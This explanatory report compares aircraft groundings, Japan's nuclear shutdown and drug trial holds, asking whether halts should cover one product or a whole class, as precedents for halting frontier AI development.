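# Halting one product or a whole class: aviation, nuclear and drug regulation as precedents for AI halts

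## What is the difference between halting one product and halting a whole class?

A safety halt stops the use, testing or sale of a product that may be dangerous. Regulators order most safety halts, but companies sometimes halt their own products. Whoever orders the halt must decide its scope, meaning which products, makers and territories it covers. The halt might cover only the product that failed, everything its maker sells, or every product of the same kind.

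In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), covered the two models in its title, and older 737s kept flying. In Japan, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, reactors of every design eventually went idle. When the Tomari 3 reactor went offline in May 2012, the country had no nuclear power for the first time since 1970, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* (2012).

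The 737 MAX grounding was a type-specific halt, an order or decision that stops one design, product or developer's model while comparable ones continue. Japan's nuclear shutdown was a class-wide halt, which stops all products of a kind, whoever makes them. Developers and governments face the same choice over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A halt on training could apply to one model, one company or all developers. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and drugs have made such decisions repeatedly, and the results are documented.

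### From one unit to a whole sector

Between a single machine and an entire industry there are several places where a halt can stop.

| Scope | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | One aircraft with a cracked engine mount | Other aircraft of that design |
| Part or variant | One engine model, or the MAX series within the 737 line | The rest of the design family |
| Design | Every McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner | The maker's other aircraft, and its rivals' |
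| One maker's products | Everything from McDonnell Douglas | Rivals' products |
| Technology class | All boiling water reactors, whoever built them | Reactors of other types |
| Sector | All nuclear power in a country | Coal, gas and other sources |

A type-specific halt covers a variant, a design or one maker's range, while a class-wide halt covers a technology or a sector. Stopping a single unit is ordinary enforcement, and the question of scope arises only when someone suspects that the next unit has the same fault. These boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The 737 MAX, for example, could count as a whole design or as a late variant of a design from the 1960s.

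Regulators often move along this range as evidence comes in. The FAA did so within two weeks in 1979, as Judge Robb (1981) recounts in the US appeals court decision *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*. On 25 May a DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine, along with the pylon that held it to the wing, and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the pylon mounts on US-registered DC-10s. The inspections revealed cracks, so on 29 May the FAA ordered more thorough and more frequent inspections and grounded US-registered DC-10s until airlines had carried them out. On the evening of 5 June it confirmed that two more aircraft had cracks, which the first round of inspections had missed. At 2.20 the next morning the head of the FAA suspended approval of the whole design, and later that day he barred foreign-registered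 DC-10s from US airspace.

The appropriate scope of the halt depended heavily on the kind of fault the FAA was dealing with. By 2 June US accident investigators had linked a pattern of cracks to a shortcut by some maintenance crews, who used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon in one piece, although McDonnell Douglas recommended taking the engine off first. For a fault caused by that shortcut, the FAA could in principle have halted only the aircraft of the airlines that used it. But a crack on a United Airlines DC-10 apparently had another cause, and the FAA at first judged that the cracks it confirmed on 5 June were also unrelated to maintenance, then reversed that judgment on review. If the pylon itself was weak, every DC-10 was suspect. Nothing in the court's account suggested a problem beyond the DC-10, and even at its widest the halt covered only that type.

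### Territory

The scope of a halt also depends on jurisdiction, because a national order binds only those the regulator has power over. An aircraft can be registered in one country and land every day in another.

The DC-10 case led to a lawsuit for this reason. After the FAA acted, several foreign governments suspended their own DC-10s. European authorities then agreed on a special inspection programme, and on 19 June the British regulator let British-registered DC-10s fly again. Other European regulators took similar action. The United States kept all of these aircraft out until 13 July, when it lifted the whole suspension.

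The airlines argued that the bar broke Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The article requires each country to recognise the airworthiness certificates that other countries issue to aircraft on their own registers, provided that the requirements behind them meet an international minimum. The court agreed with the airlines. It held that a country could refuse a foreign certificate only if the issuing country had fallen below the minimum, which the FAA had never claimed. The government also relied on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. The court read Article 9 as allowing a country to keep out all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, but not to single out one type.

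The court expressed no opinion on the government's argument that foreign certificates lose their basis once the country of design suspends its own approval, since the record did not show that the foreign certificates were based on the American one. The British had demanded extra evidence of their own. Where other countries copy the approval of the country of design, a suspension by that country might have a much wider effect.

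The 2019 orders defined where they applied more carefully. The FAA order bound US airlines wherever they flew and anyone flying a MAX in US territory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued two orders. The first grounded the MAX models for operators under European rules, and EASA revised it two weeks later as *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019). The second, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), stopped foreign airlines' commercial flights into, within or out of the EU. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Directive SD-2019/001* (2019) banned UK-registered MAXs from flying anywhere in the world and also addressed aircraft from third countries.

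The American order of 2019 applied to foreign aircraft much as the 1979 bar had, but EASA and the British authority had already acted, so the FAA was not overriding a judgement by either that the aircraft was safe. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the order and relied on Article 33. From then on, the FAA would restrict a foreign MAX only if the home authority did not require the corrected design or something at least as safe.

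### What the licence covers

A regulator can most easily stop whatever it licenses, which in aviation is the aircraft's design. A type certificate is the approval of that design, and the airworthiness of every aircraft built to the design depends on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.41 Type certificate* (2024), the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations and the certificate data sheet. Under the Code's *§ 21.51 Duration* (2024), it lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. The FAA stopped the DC-10 by suspending its type certificate.

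The data sheet from EASA (2025) puts every 737 under one certificate, from the 737-100, which the FAA approved in December 1967, to the MAX. Boeing (2018) announced an amended certificate, not a new one, for the MAX 9. Suspending the whole certificate would have called into question half a century of aircraft just to stop the newest ones. So the FAA named models in an emergency order, and EASA's directive cited the shared certificate by number but applied to only two models.

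EASA's instrument was an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying specified aircraft, engines or parts. *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets a two-part legal test for the American version. The FAA must find an unsafe condition in a product and must also find it "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The test therefore covers shared faults, but only within one design. If two manufacturers made the same mistake independently, the FAA would need a separate finding for each. Engines are a partial exception because an engine counts as a product in its own right, so a directive on an engine model can cover that model on any aircraft that carries it.

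Nuclear licences cover individual plants rather than reactor designs. Under Section 7 of the *German Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz)*, an operator needs a licence to build, run or hold a "stationary installation", which means a particular plant in a particular place. The criteria include the reliability and qualifications of the people in charge, protection against sabotage and the choice of site, all of which can differ between two reactors of identical design. An authority can therefore stop one plant through its licence. Stopping a type of reactor, or all reactors, takes either many separate orders or a decision by the legislature. The German legislature made such a decision in Section 7, which rules out further licences for new nuclear power plants of any design.

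A class-wide halt can also result from withholding permission for individual units, as happened with Japan's nuclear reactors. The government required stress tests, and each reactor had to undergo the first phase while offline for its regular inspection. Reactors stopped one after another on their ordinary schedules, and for a time none received final permission to restart.

Drug regulators give permission twice, first for testing and then for sale. In the United States, a sponsor, the company or researcher legally responsible for a drug trial, may give an experimental drug to people only under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can then impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. Selling the drug requires a further approval, which covers one company's product for stated uses. The FDA can withdraw that approval or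 leave the drug on sale with a stronger warning, an option that a grounding order does not offer. Sponsors who test nearly identical treatments hold separate applications, so to halt all their trials the FDA must act on each application and have a reason that applies to each.

### Two ways to get the scope wrong

A halt is too narrow if some products with the fault keep operating, and too wide if it stops products without the fault. When it is too wide, users of the sound products turn to substitutes, which have their own drawbacks and dangers.

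A halt can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose a defective control unit is installed in half of one manufacturer's aircraft and in some of a rival's. Grounding all of the first manufacturer's aircraft would stop the half without the defect, while the rival's defective aircraft would keep flying.

When regulators decide on a halt, nobody knows how much of the class shares the fault. The first DC-10 inspections looked like a proportionate response, but they missed cracked mounts on two aircraft. In Japan, idling the reactors added about $40 billion a year in fossil fuel imports, according to World Nuclear News. Whether that halt was too wide depends on how many of the idle plants shared the weaknesses of Fukushima Daiichi, which the stress tests were meant to find out. The halt covered both pressurized water reactors and boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi.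 Japan's regulator later gave priority to restarting the pressurized water reactors because of public safety concerns about boiling water reactors, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

The harm from halting too little is also easier to see than the harm from halting too much. A second crash has a date and a list of victims, while the harm from idling sound products is spread across fuel bills and cancelled journeys, and people can argue for years about how much of it the halt caused. This is likely to push regulators towards wide halts straight after an accident. Owners who believe their products are sound put some pressure the other way by complaining at once. British Caledonian, for example, was in court three weeks after the United States shut out its DC-10s.

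### How to compare one halt with another

Five questions make halts in such different fields comparable: what evidence existed, who decided, what the halt stopped, what ended it and what followed.

The evidence for a halt is best judged by what the regulator knew when it ordered the halt, because a lucky guess about scope and a well-founded one look identical afterwards. The FAA grounded the MAX on "the possibility of a shared cause", and EASA did so because it could not exclude similar causes. The FAA only later determined that the two accidents had a common cause, meaning one fault or condition that can make several products fail. The halt covered the same models throughout, but the confidence behind it grew considerably.

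Who decided matters because several bodies may each hold a veto, so a halt can continue even after the regulator is satisfied. EIA (2013) explained that a restart in Japan needed approval from both the new nuclear regulator and an agency of the economy ministry. Local consent also mattered. In May 2012, two reactors at Ohi had passed their tests and had the national government's support, but they remained idle because they lacked local consent.

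A halt often does not stop every use of a product. The FAA let MAXs already in the air finish their flights, and it could permit flights without passengers for storage, repair and testing. EASA's directive on foreign airlines covered only commercial flights. Exceptions like these let the maker keep working on a fix while passengers stay off the aircraft.

The DC-10 suspension lasted about five weeks, and the MAX suspension lasted about twenty months, until the FAA approved a corrected design. Japan's reactors restarted one at a time. The first to restart under the new safety rules did so in August 2015, after nearly two years without any nuclear generation, according to EIA's *Japan restarts first nuclear reactor under new safety rules* (2015).

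What followed the halt is the hardest of the five to interpret. It includes later accidents, the substitutes people used, the rivals who gained and any ruling that the halt was unlawful. The absence of crashes during a grounding cannot show whether the scope was right, because grounded aircraft do not crash whether or not they are sound.

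## Why was every 737 MAX grounded but no older 737?

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when it should not have. Older 737s do not have MCAS, which partly explains why they kept flying. But when the FAA grounded the MAX, it had not yet established that MCAS caused the second crash, and it had known for four months what MCAS did in the first.

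### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger, more powerful engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG. Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward (FAA, 2020, *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*). In a few unusual situations, such as near a stall, the new engines make the control column feel lighter than federal rules allow. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the NG to pilots, and it chose to meet the rule with software.

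MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft between nose-up and nose-down. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and this angle rises above a threshold, MCAS turns the stabilizer to push the nose down, which makes the control column harder to pull back. When the angle falls, MCAS reverses the movement.

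The original version used only one of the two vanes, and a false reading could lead to a crash in five steps:

1. The vane reports a high angle of attack although the aircraft is climbing normally. On the Lion Air aircraft, the replacement sensor was off by 21 degrees after a refurbishment in Florida, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.
2. Once the flaps are up, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed it can move it by 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
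3. The pilots correct this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. When they release the switches, MCAS resets.
4. Five seconds later MCAS pushes the nose down again by the same amount, regardless of where the stabilizer already is.
5. The movements add up until the pilots can no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

Pilots could break this cycle with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely. But most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight crew manual and the FAA had agreed. A cockpit alert that warned when the two vanes gave different readings worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not.

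The MAX and the older 737 NG have much in common. Both have the Speed Trim System, the larger function that MCAS belongs to, and the MAX's flight control computers date back to a 1996 design. Only MCAS was new, so the corrected MCAS software did not apply to the NG, and the FAA left the NG out of its review.

The boundary would have been different if the fault had been different. A supplier's plating process had weakened some slat tracks, the parts that guide panels on the front edge of the wing. In 2019 the FAA ordered inspections of the affected aircraft, regardless of the age of their design. The penalties it proposed against Boeing covered 133 NGs and 178 MAXs.

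### The forecast of 15 more crashes

The FAA received data from the Lion Air flight recorder on 4 November 2018. Three days later it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, telling crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer started moving by itself. The FAA meant this as a stopgap until Boeing changed the software. It reasoned from the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight that an average crew could work out the problem without any warning. A draft of the directive named MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference, and most pilots first learned of the system from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

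On 3 December FAA staff estimated the remaining risk, using a standard method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They asked how many crashes the fault would cause over the life of the fleet if crews had the new directive but Boeing never fixed MCAS. The House Transportation Committee set out their inputs:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years.
- One pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired.
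- Each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The result was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

The weakest input was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to handle the fault. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds to recognise a runaway stabilizer and react. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about this test, so the analysts probably did not know of it. They did know that two crews had faced the fault in service and that one had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had the new directive, but they gave little support for a rate as low as one in 100. If one pilot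 in ten failed and the other inputs stayed the same, the forecast would be about 150 crashes.

Rough arithmetic helps explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, 400 aircraft flying for seven months have about a 2% chance of a crash. That risk may have looked tolerable, although the risk over the life of the fleet was clearly unacceptable.

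It is unclear whether anyone senior at the FAA reasoned this way. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the analysis. He said in defence that "pilots are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Steve Dickson, who later led the FAA, testified that the agency had not known the root cause at the time, but then wrote to the committee that after the accident it knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The FAA would not tell the committee who had known about the analysis.

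Democrats led the House investigation, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Republicans called its report partisan. But the forecast comes from an FAA document, and the Transportation Department's inspector general was also critical. He found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*. They began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in early January 2019, a month after their colleagues calculated the risk.

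Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, all with the original software.

### Four days in March

Ethiopia grounded the MAX on Sunday, the day of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and China followed on Monday, according to *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* (Fehrm, 2020). By Tuesday, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had done the same. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Transportation Committee staff, 2020) notes that the European Union and Canada also acted before the United States.

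On Monday the FAA told other authorities that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On Tuesday evening its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding.

By then the FAA had ground-station data on part of the flight's altitude and speed, and more detailed satellite tracking that had arrived on Monday. Analysts worked on the data until the early hours of Wednesday. That morning Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths from both accidents overlaid, and they looked alike. Boeing also told him that part of the flap mechanism had been found in the wreckage in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so it could have been active. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the grounding at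 3 p.m.

In 2023 the inspector general reported that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended a grounding before the agency ordered one, because the accidents looked similar to them. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, according to the NZ Herald. An FAA official said this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Airlinerwatch (2023) reported that the engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data was lacking.

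The FAA had reasons to wait. The first raw data was not specific enough to compare with the Lion Air records, according to the inspector general's findings as quoted by AVweb, and there were early signs that MCAS might not be involved. Shepardson reported that FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities had grounded the aircraft without data linking the accidents. A regulator that acts without a suspected fault also has trouble deciding which aircraft to stop and what must change before they fly again. If a bomb or a maintenance error had caused the Ethiopian crash, grounding every MAX would have achieved nothing.

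The first argument for acting at once was that the accidents were so unusual. Two aircraft from a fleet of fewer than 400 had crashed within five months, both within minutes of takeoff. The FAA also knew of an unsafe condition in the design, had a forecast of further crashes, and had relied on a stopgap that might have just failed. And it could have lifted a grounding within days if the data had pointed to a different cause.

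On balance, the regulators that acted first had the stronger case, because the FAA already suspected a specific fault. The inspector general found that the FAA's steps were in line with its own process for assessing risk after an accident, as HSToday reported, but he also found weaknesses in that process. One was a lack of measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to Shepardson. The December forecast had depended on a guess about those reactions.

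### What the order covered

Both aircraft that crashed were 737-8s. The FAA's order also covered the 737-9, which had not crashed, because the two models share "nearly identical design features". The order describes the MAX series by its new engines and larger cockpit displays, and does not mention MCAS. The FAA issued it because of similarities between the accidents that might point to a shared cause.

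Grounding the whole MAX series let the FAA act before it knew the cause of the crashes. The grounding covered any fault that was new in the MAX, whether in the software, the engines or the displays. The FAA took the risk that the MAX had inherited the fault from the 737 NG, which was still flying.

The legal basis also suited an early decision. The FAA used its power to act immediately in an emergency rather than an airworthiness directive, which requires a finding that the design is unsafe. The ban would last until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it.

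The order applied only to US airlines and US territory, so other authorities were responsible for most of the fleet. Of the 387 MAXs worldwide, 74 were on the US register, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019).

### The conditions for return

In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software fix might take about six weeks. The FAA approved the final design two years later. By then the FAA had identified seven safety issues and required a change for each.

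| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one vane | MCAS compares both vanes and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS repeated its commands | One activation each time the angle of attack rises too high |
| The movements added up | A limit that leaves pilots enough control through the column |
| Crews could not manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
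| The disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | The alert is standard on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The flight computers check each other's commands |
| A miscalibrated vane passed its repair checks | An extra check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft |

While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault in the sixth row, which had not caused either crash. They also found wiring that did not meet the separation rules, and the FAA rejected Boeing's request to leave it in place.

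Training was a commercial problem for Boeing, which had sold the MAX on the promise that 737 NG pilots would not need simulator sessions. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the two generations interchangeably. But in January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* reports that the FAA's final terms included this training.

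The FAA had grounded the whole series in one afternoon, but after it rescinded the order on 18 November 2020, the aircraft returned to service one at a time. No existing US aircraft could return that day, because an airworthiness directive replaced the ban and required owners to make the changes before each aircraft flew again. Owners also had to test the sensors and make a flight without passengers to check that the aircraft was ready. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) explains that the agency itself inspected each MAX built during the grounding before certifying it.

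Other regulators made their own decisions about returning the MAX to service, as they had about grounding it. EASA carried out an extended design review and published its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA lifted its grounding order.

### What the halt prevented, and what its timing cost

The scope of the halt was sound, because the FAA's review traced both accidents to a function that every MAX had and no older 737 did. Grounding only the 737-8 would have left the same software flying in the 737-9, while including the older 737 NG would have stopped aircraft that could not have the fault. When a 737-9 lost a door plug in January 2024, the FAA again matched the halt to the fault and grounded 171 aircraft of that model.

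The number of crashes the halt prevented is much harder to estimate. Without it, the MAX would probably have flown with the old software until about July 2019. The Seattle engineer's draft figure implies about a 44% chance of another crash in those four months, while the December forecast implies a chance of between 1% and 2%. The second crash makes the lower estimate hard to believe, but the higher one comes from an unfinished analysis.

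The halt also led to a better repair. Boeing first concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets, and the FAA widened the work only after months of testing. If the MAX had stayed in service, Boeing might have delivered the narrower fix and left the computer fault and the wiring for later.

The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*, and airlines had to use other aircraft on the affected routes.

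No one died because the FAA hesitated for three days in March, since no MAX crashed in that time. Even on the engineer's figure, the chance of a crash in any three days was only about 1.4%. But if the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018, when it had its own forecast of further crashes, the 157 people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight would not have died in that accident. To do that, it would have had to ground a new aircraft after a single crash, for what it then expected to be seven months, while its staff believed that 99 pilots in 100 would cope.

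## When do aviation regulators stop only one engine, part or variant?

The 737 MAX grounding covered a whole generation of one airliner. But aircraft of the same generation can differ in their engines, exits or flight-computer software. Engineers call each combination a configuration. A regulator can limit a halt to one configuration if it can identify the suspect part and records show which aircraft have it.

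Four recent halts and an older one started from a suspect part, and the regulators drew the boundary in different places.

| Start | Aircraft covered | Number | Duration | Test for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Boeing 777s with one Pratt & Whitney engine | 128 worldwide, 59 of them already in storage | About 15 months at United Airlines | Inspected fan blades and a stronger structure around the engine |
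| January 2024 | Boeing 737-9s with a plug in place of a mid-cabin door | 171 worldwide | Just under three weeks for the first aircraft | Approved inspection of the plugs and their fastenings |
| November 2025 | Airbus A320-family aircraft with one version of a flight computer | About 6,000 worldwide | Hours or days for most | Older software or a replacement computer |
| November 2025 | All MD-11s, then all DC-10s | 167 on the US register | Six months for the first MD-11s | For the MD-11, a new part in the engine mount |
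| June 1979 | All DC-10s | About 140 on the US register, plus foreign aircraft in US airspace | Five weeks | FAA finding that the design met the rules |

### The 777's engines

On 20 February 2021 a fan blade broke in the right engine of a United Airlines 777 that had just left Denver for Honolulu. Parts of the engine's casing fell on a suburb, but the crew landed safely and nobody was hurt. The engine was a Pratt & Whitney PW4000 with a 112-inch fan and hollow titanium fan blades. A fatigue crack had started inside the blade, where mechanics could not see it.

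The Denver failure was the third of its kind in three years. After the first, on another United 777 in 2018, the FAA had ordered airlines to check the blades every 6,500 flights with thermal acoustic imaging, which vibrates a blade and detects the heat a crack gives off. The Denver blade broke fewer than 3,000 flights after its last check.

The FAA's emergency order of 23 February required airlines to inspect the fan blades before the aircraft flew again. The order applied to named engine models, and it stopped only 777s because no other aircraft used this fan. 777s with General Electric or Rolls-Royce engines kept flying, as did other aircraft with smaller PW4000s, which have a different fan. On the day of the Denver failure, a 747 freighter with smaller PW4000s had also dropped engine parts on a town in the Netherlands, but EASA saw no similarity between the two failures at that stage.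 Halting every engine called a PW4000 would have stopped many aircraft that did not have hollow fan blades.

The 777s were grounded for 15 months, longer than blade inspections alone would have taken, because the broken blade had done too much damage to the structure around the engine. In March 2022 the FAA required changes to that structure, so both the aircraft and the engine had to meet conditions before flights resumed. The long wait was easier for airlines to manage during the pandemic, when they had spare aircraft. Japan Airlines retired its affected 777s early.

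### Two aircraft with the same door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening used as an emergency exit on 737-9s with more seats. The next day the FAA grounded only 737-9s with a plug, so those with a working door in the same place could keep flying.

The order prohibited further flight until owners had inspected the aircraft by a method the FAA approved. No approved method existed yet, so in practice the order grounded the aircraft with no end date. The FAA wanted data from inspections of 40 aircraft before approving a procedure, which it did on 24 January.

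The older 737-900ER has the same plug design. On 21 January the FAA recommended that operators inspect the plugs, but it did not ground the aircraft, even though some operators had already reported issues with the bolts. The FAA pointed to the model's record of 3.9 million flights without a plug problem.

That record was good evidence because this kind of fault tends to appear early. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in February that the four bolts that should have held the Alaska plug in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and closed it without replacing the bolts. A plug without bolts tends to work loose, and this one came out about two months after delivery. An aircraft that had flown for years with its plug in place was therefore unlikely to have the same fault. Years of service would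 have been much weaker evidence of safety for a part that cracks with age.

The configuration was only a rough guide to which aircraft were at risk, because the fault lay in assembly, not in the plug's design. Workers who left out one set of bolts might also leave out others on aircraft without a plug. The FAA dealt with that risk separately, by auditing Boeing's production and barring it from increasing the rate at which it built 737 MAXs.

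### Six thousand aircraft in one weekend

The A320 order covered about 35 times as many aircraft as the 737-9 order, though it followed a much milder event. On 30 October 2025 an A320 briefly descended without a command from the crew. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancun to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds.

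Airbus suspected one version of the elevator aileron computer, the ELAC B L104, which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus's analysis showed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overstress the airframe.

EASA issued its emergency order on 28 November, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) restates the terms. The order applied to A319s, A320s and A321s of every serial number but treated them as two groups:

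- Aircraft with the suspect version had to have it replaced or modified "before next flight" after 29 November. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.
- All other aircraft could keep flying, but nobody could install the suspect version on them.

Most of the affected aircraft only needed their previous software reinstalled. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that this took a few hours at most and that airlines could do it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware and waited longer. On 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

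Because the fix was quick, the A320 order took away less flying time than two much smaller groundings, by a rough estimate. If 6,000 aircraft each lose three hours, the total is 750 aircraft-days. Grounding 171 737-9s for 20 days loses about 3,400, and parking FedEx's 29 MD-11s for six months loses more than 5,000. The A320 figure leaves out the slower hardware changes and the cancelled flights, but the order still stopped by far the most aircraft for a modest loss of flying time.

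A regulator also needs less evidence when the fix is quick. EASA described the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" in one incident that hurt nobody, according to the preliminary assessment. That was enough to justify a few hours' work on each of 6,000 airliners, given that the worst case was the loss of an aircraft, but it would have been weak grounds for grounding them all for months.

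This remedy was possible because EASA was willing to accept an earlier version that airlines had already used. The MD-11 had no comparable version to return to. EASA's revised order of July 2026 kept the original requirements and also let airlines fit other approved versions.

### From the MD-11 to the DC-10

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The engine came off with its pylon, as had happened to the DC-10 at Chicago in 1979. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10.

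The FAA's first order, on 8 November, covered every MD-11. Six days later it added all DC-10s and MD-10s, which are DC-10s with a modernised cockpit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) explains that the pylon structures were "similar in design". The cause of the accident was still under investigation, and the FAA did not report cracks in any DC-10. As with the 737-9, owners had to inspect their aircraft by a method the FAA had yet to approve.

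Extending the order affected few aircraft. Only seven DC-10s were active in the United States, and 11 more DC-10s and MD-10s were in storage, according to ch-aviation. By contrast, Boeing had built about 500 of the 737-900ER, and most were in daily airline service. The FAA gave only technical reasons in both cases, and those reasons were sound, but a regulator can more easily act on a suspicion that two models share a design when few aircraft have to stop.

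The NTSB's findings in January 2026 pointed to a weakness in the mount. The rear of the pylon hangs from a bearing that sits inside two metal lugs. Fatigue had cracked one lug and the bearing's outer ring, which had split in two. The ring's cracks began at the edge of a groove. FlightGlobal's *Boeing flagged MD-11 pylon bearing concerns years before UPS crash* describes a 2011 letter from Boeing to operators about four earlier failures of the same part, on three aircraft, which had also begun at the groove.

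Boeing had concluded in 2011 that a broken ring would not endanger the flight. It recommended a visual check, normally every 60 months, and a modified bearing, but it let airlines keep fitting the original. UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have revealed the problem, and it blamed Boeing's assurance (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged they had not realised that a failed bearing could cause the lugs to break.

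AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, written by a former Boeing safety engineer, traces part of this mistake to the MD-11's 1990 certification, which did not put all the pylon lugs in the category for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Airlines inspect parts in the lower category less often and can extend the inspection intervals more easily. The bearing stayed in the lower category even after the rings had started to fail.

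If Boeing or the FAA had judged the risk correctly in 2011, a directive to replace the bearings during scheduled maintenance might have been enough. By November 2025 there had been a fatal crash and nobody had established the cause, so the FAA could not reliably tell which MD-11s were safe.

In May 2026, before the hearings took place, the FAA approved the MD-11's return to service on the condition that airlines first replace a structural component. FedEx had worked with Boeing on the new part and planned to ship the pylons to its own workshops to change the bearings, according to Kulisch in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Its pilots also had to take a refresher course. FedEx had estimated that the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, AVweb reported in *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*.

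UPS, which was subject to the same order, instead announced in January 2026 that it had retired all its MD-11s. In April Morgan McGarvey, a congressman from Kentucky, asked the FAA to ground the type permanently, citing its service history as well as the crash. FedEx has ordered 16 Boeing freighters and will retire its MD-11s by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). In July Funk reported that the NTSB might not publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027, so FedEx's aircraft returned to service before that report, on the basis of a likely cause and a new part.

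### How a narrower halt failed in 1979

Before the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate in 1979, it tried a narrower halt. When investigators linked the pylon cracks to the forklift shortcut, the agency grounded only the DC-10s that mechanics had serviced that way, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. This was even narrower than halting one configuration, because it depended on each aircraft's maintenance history.

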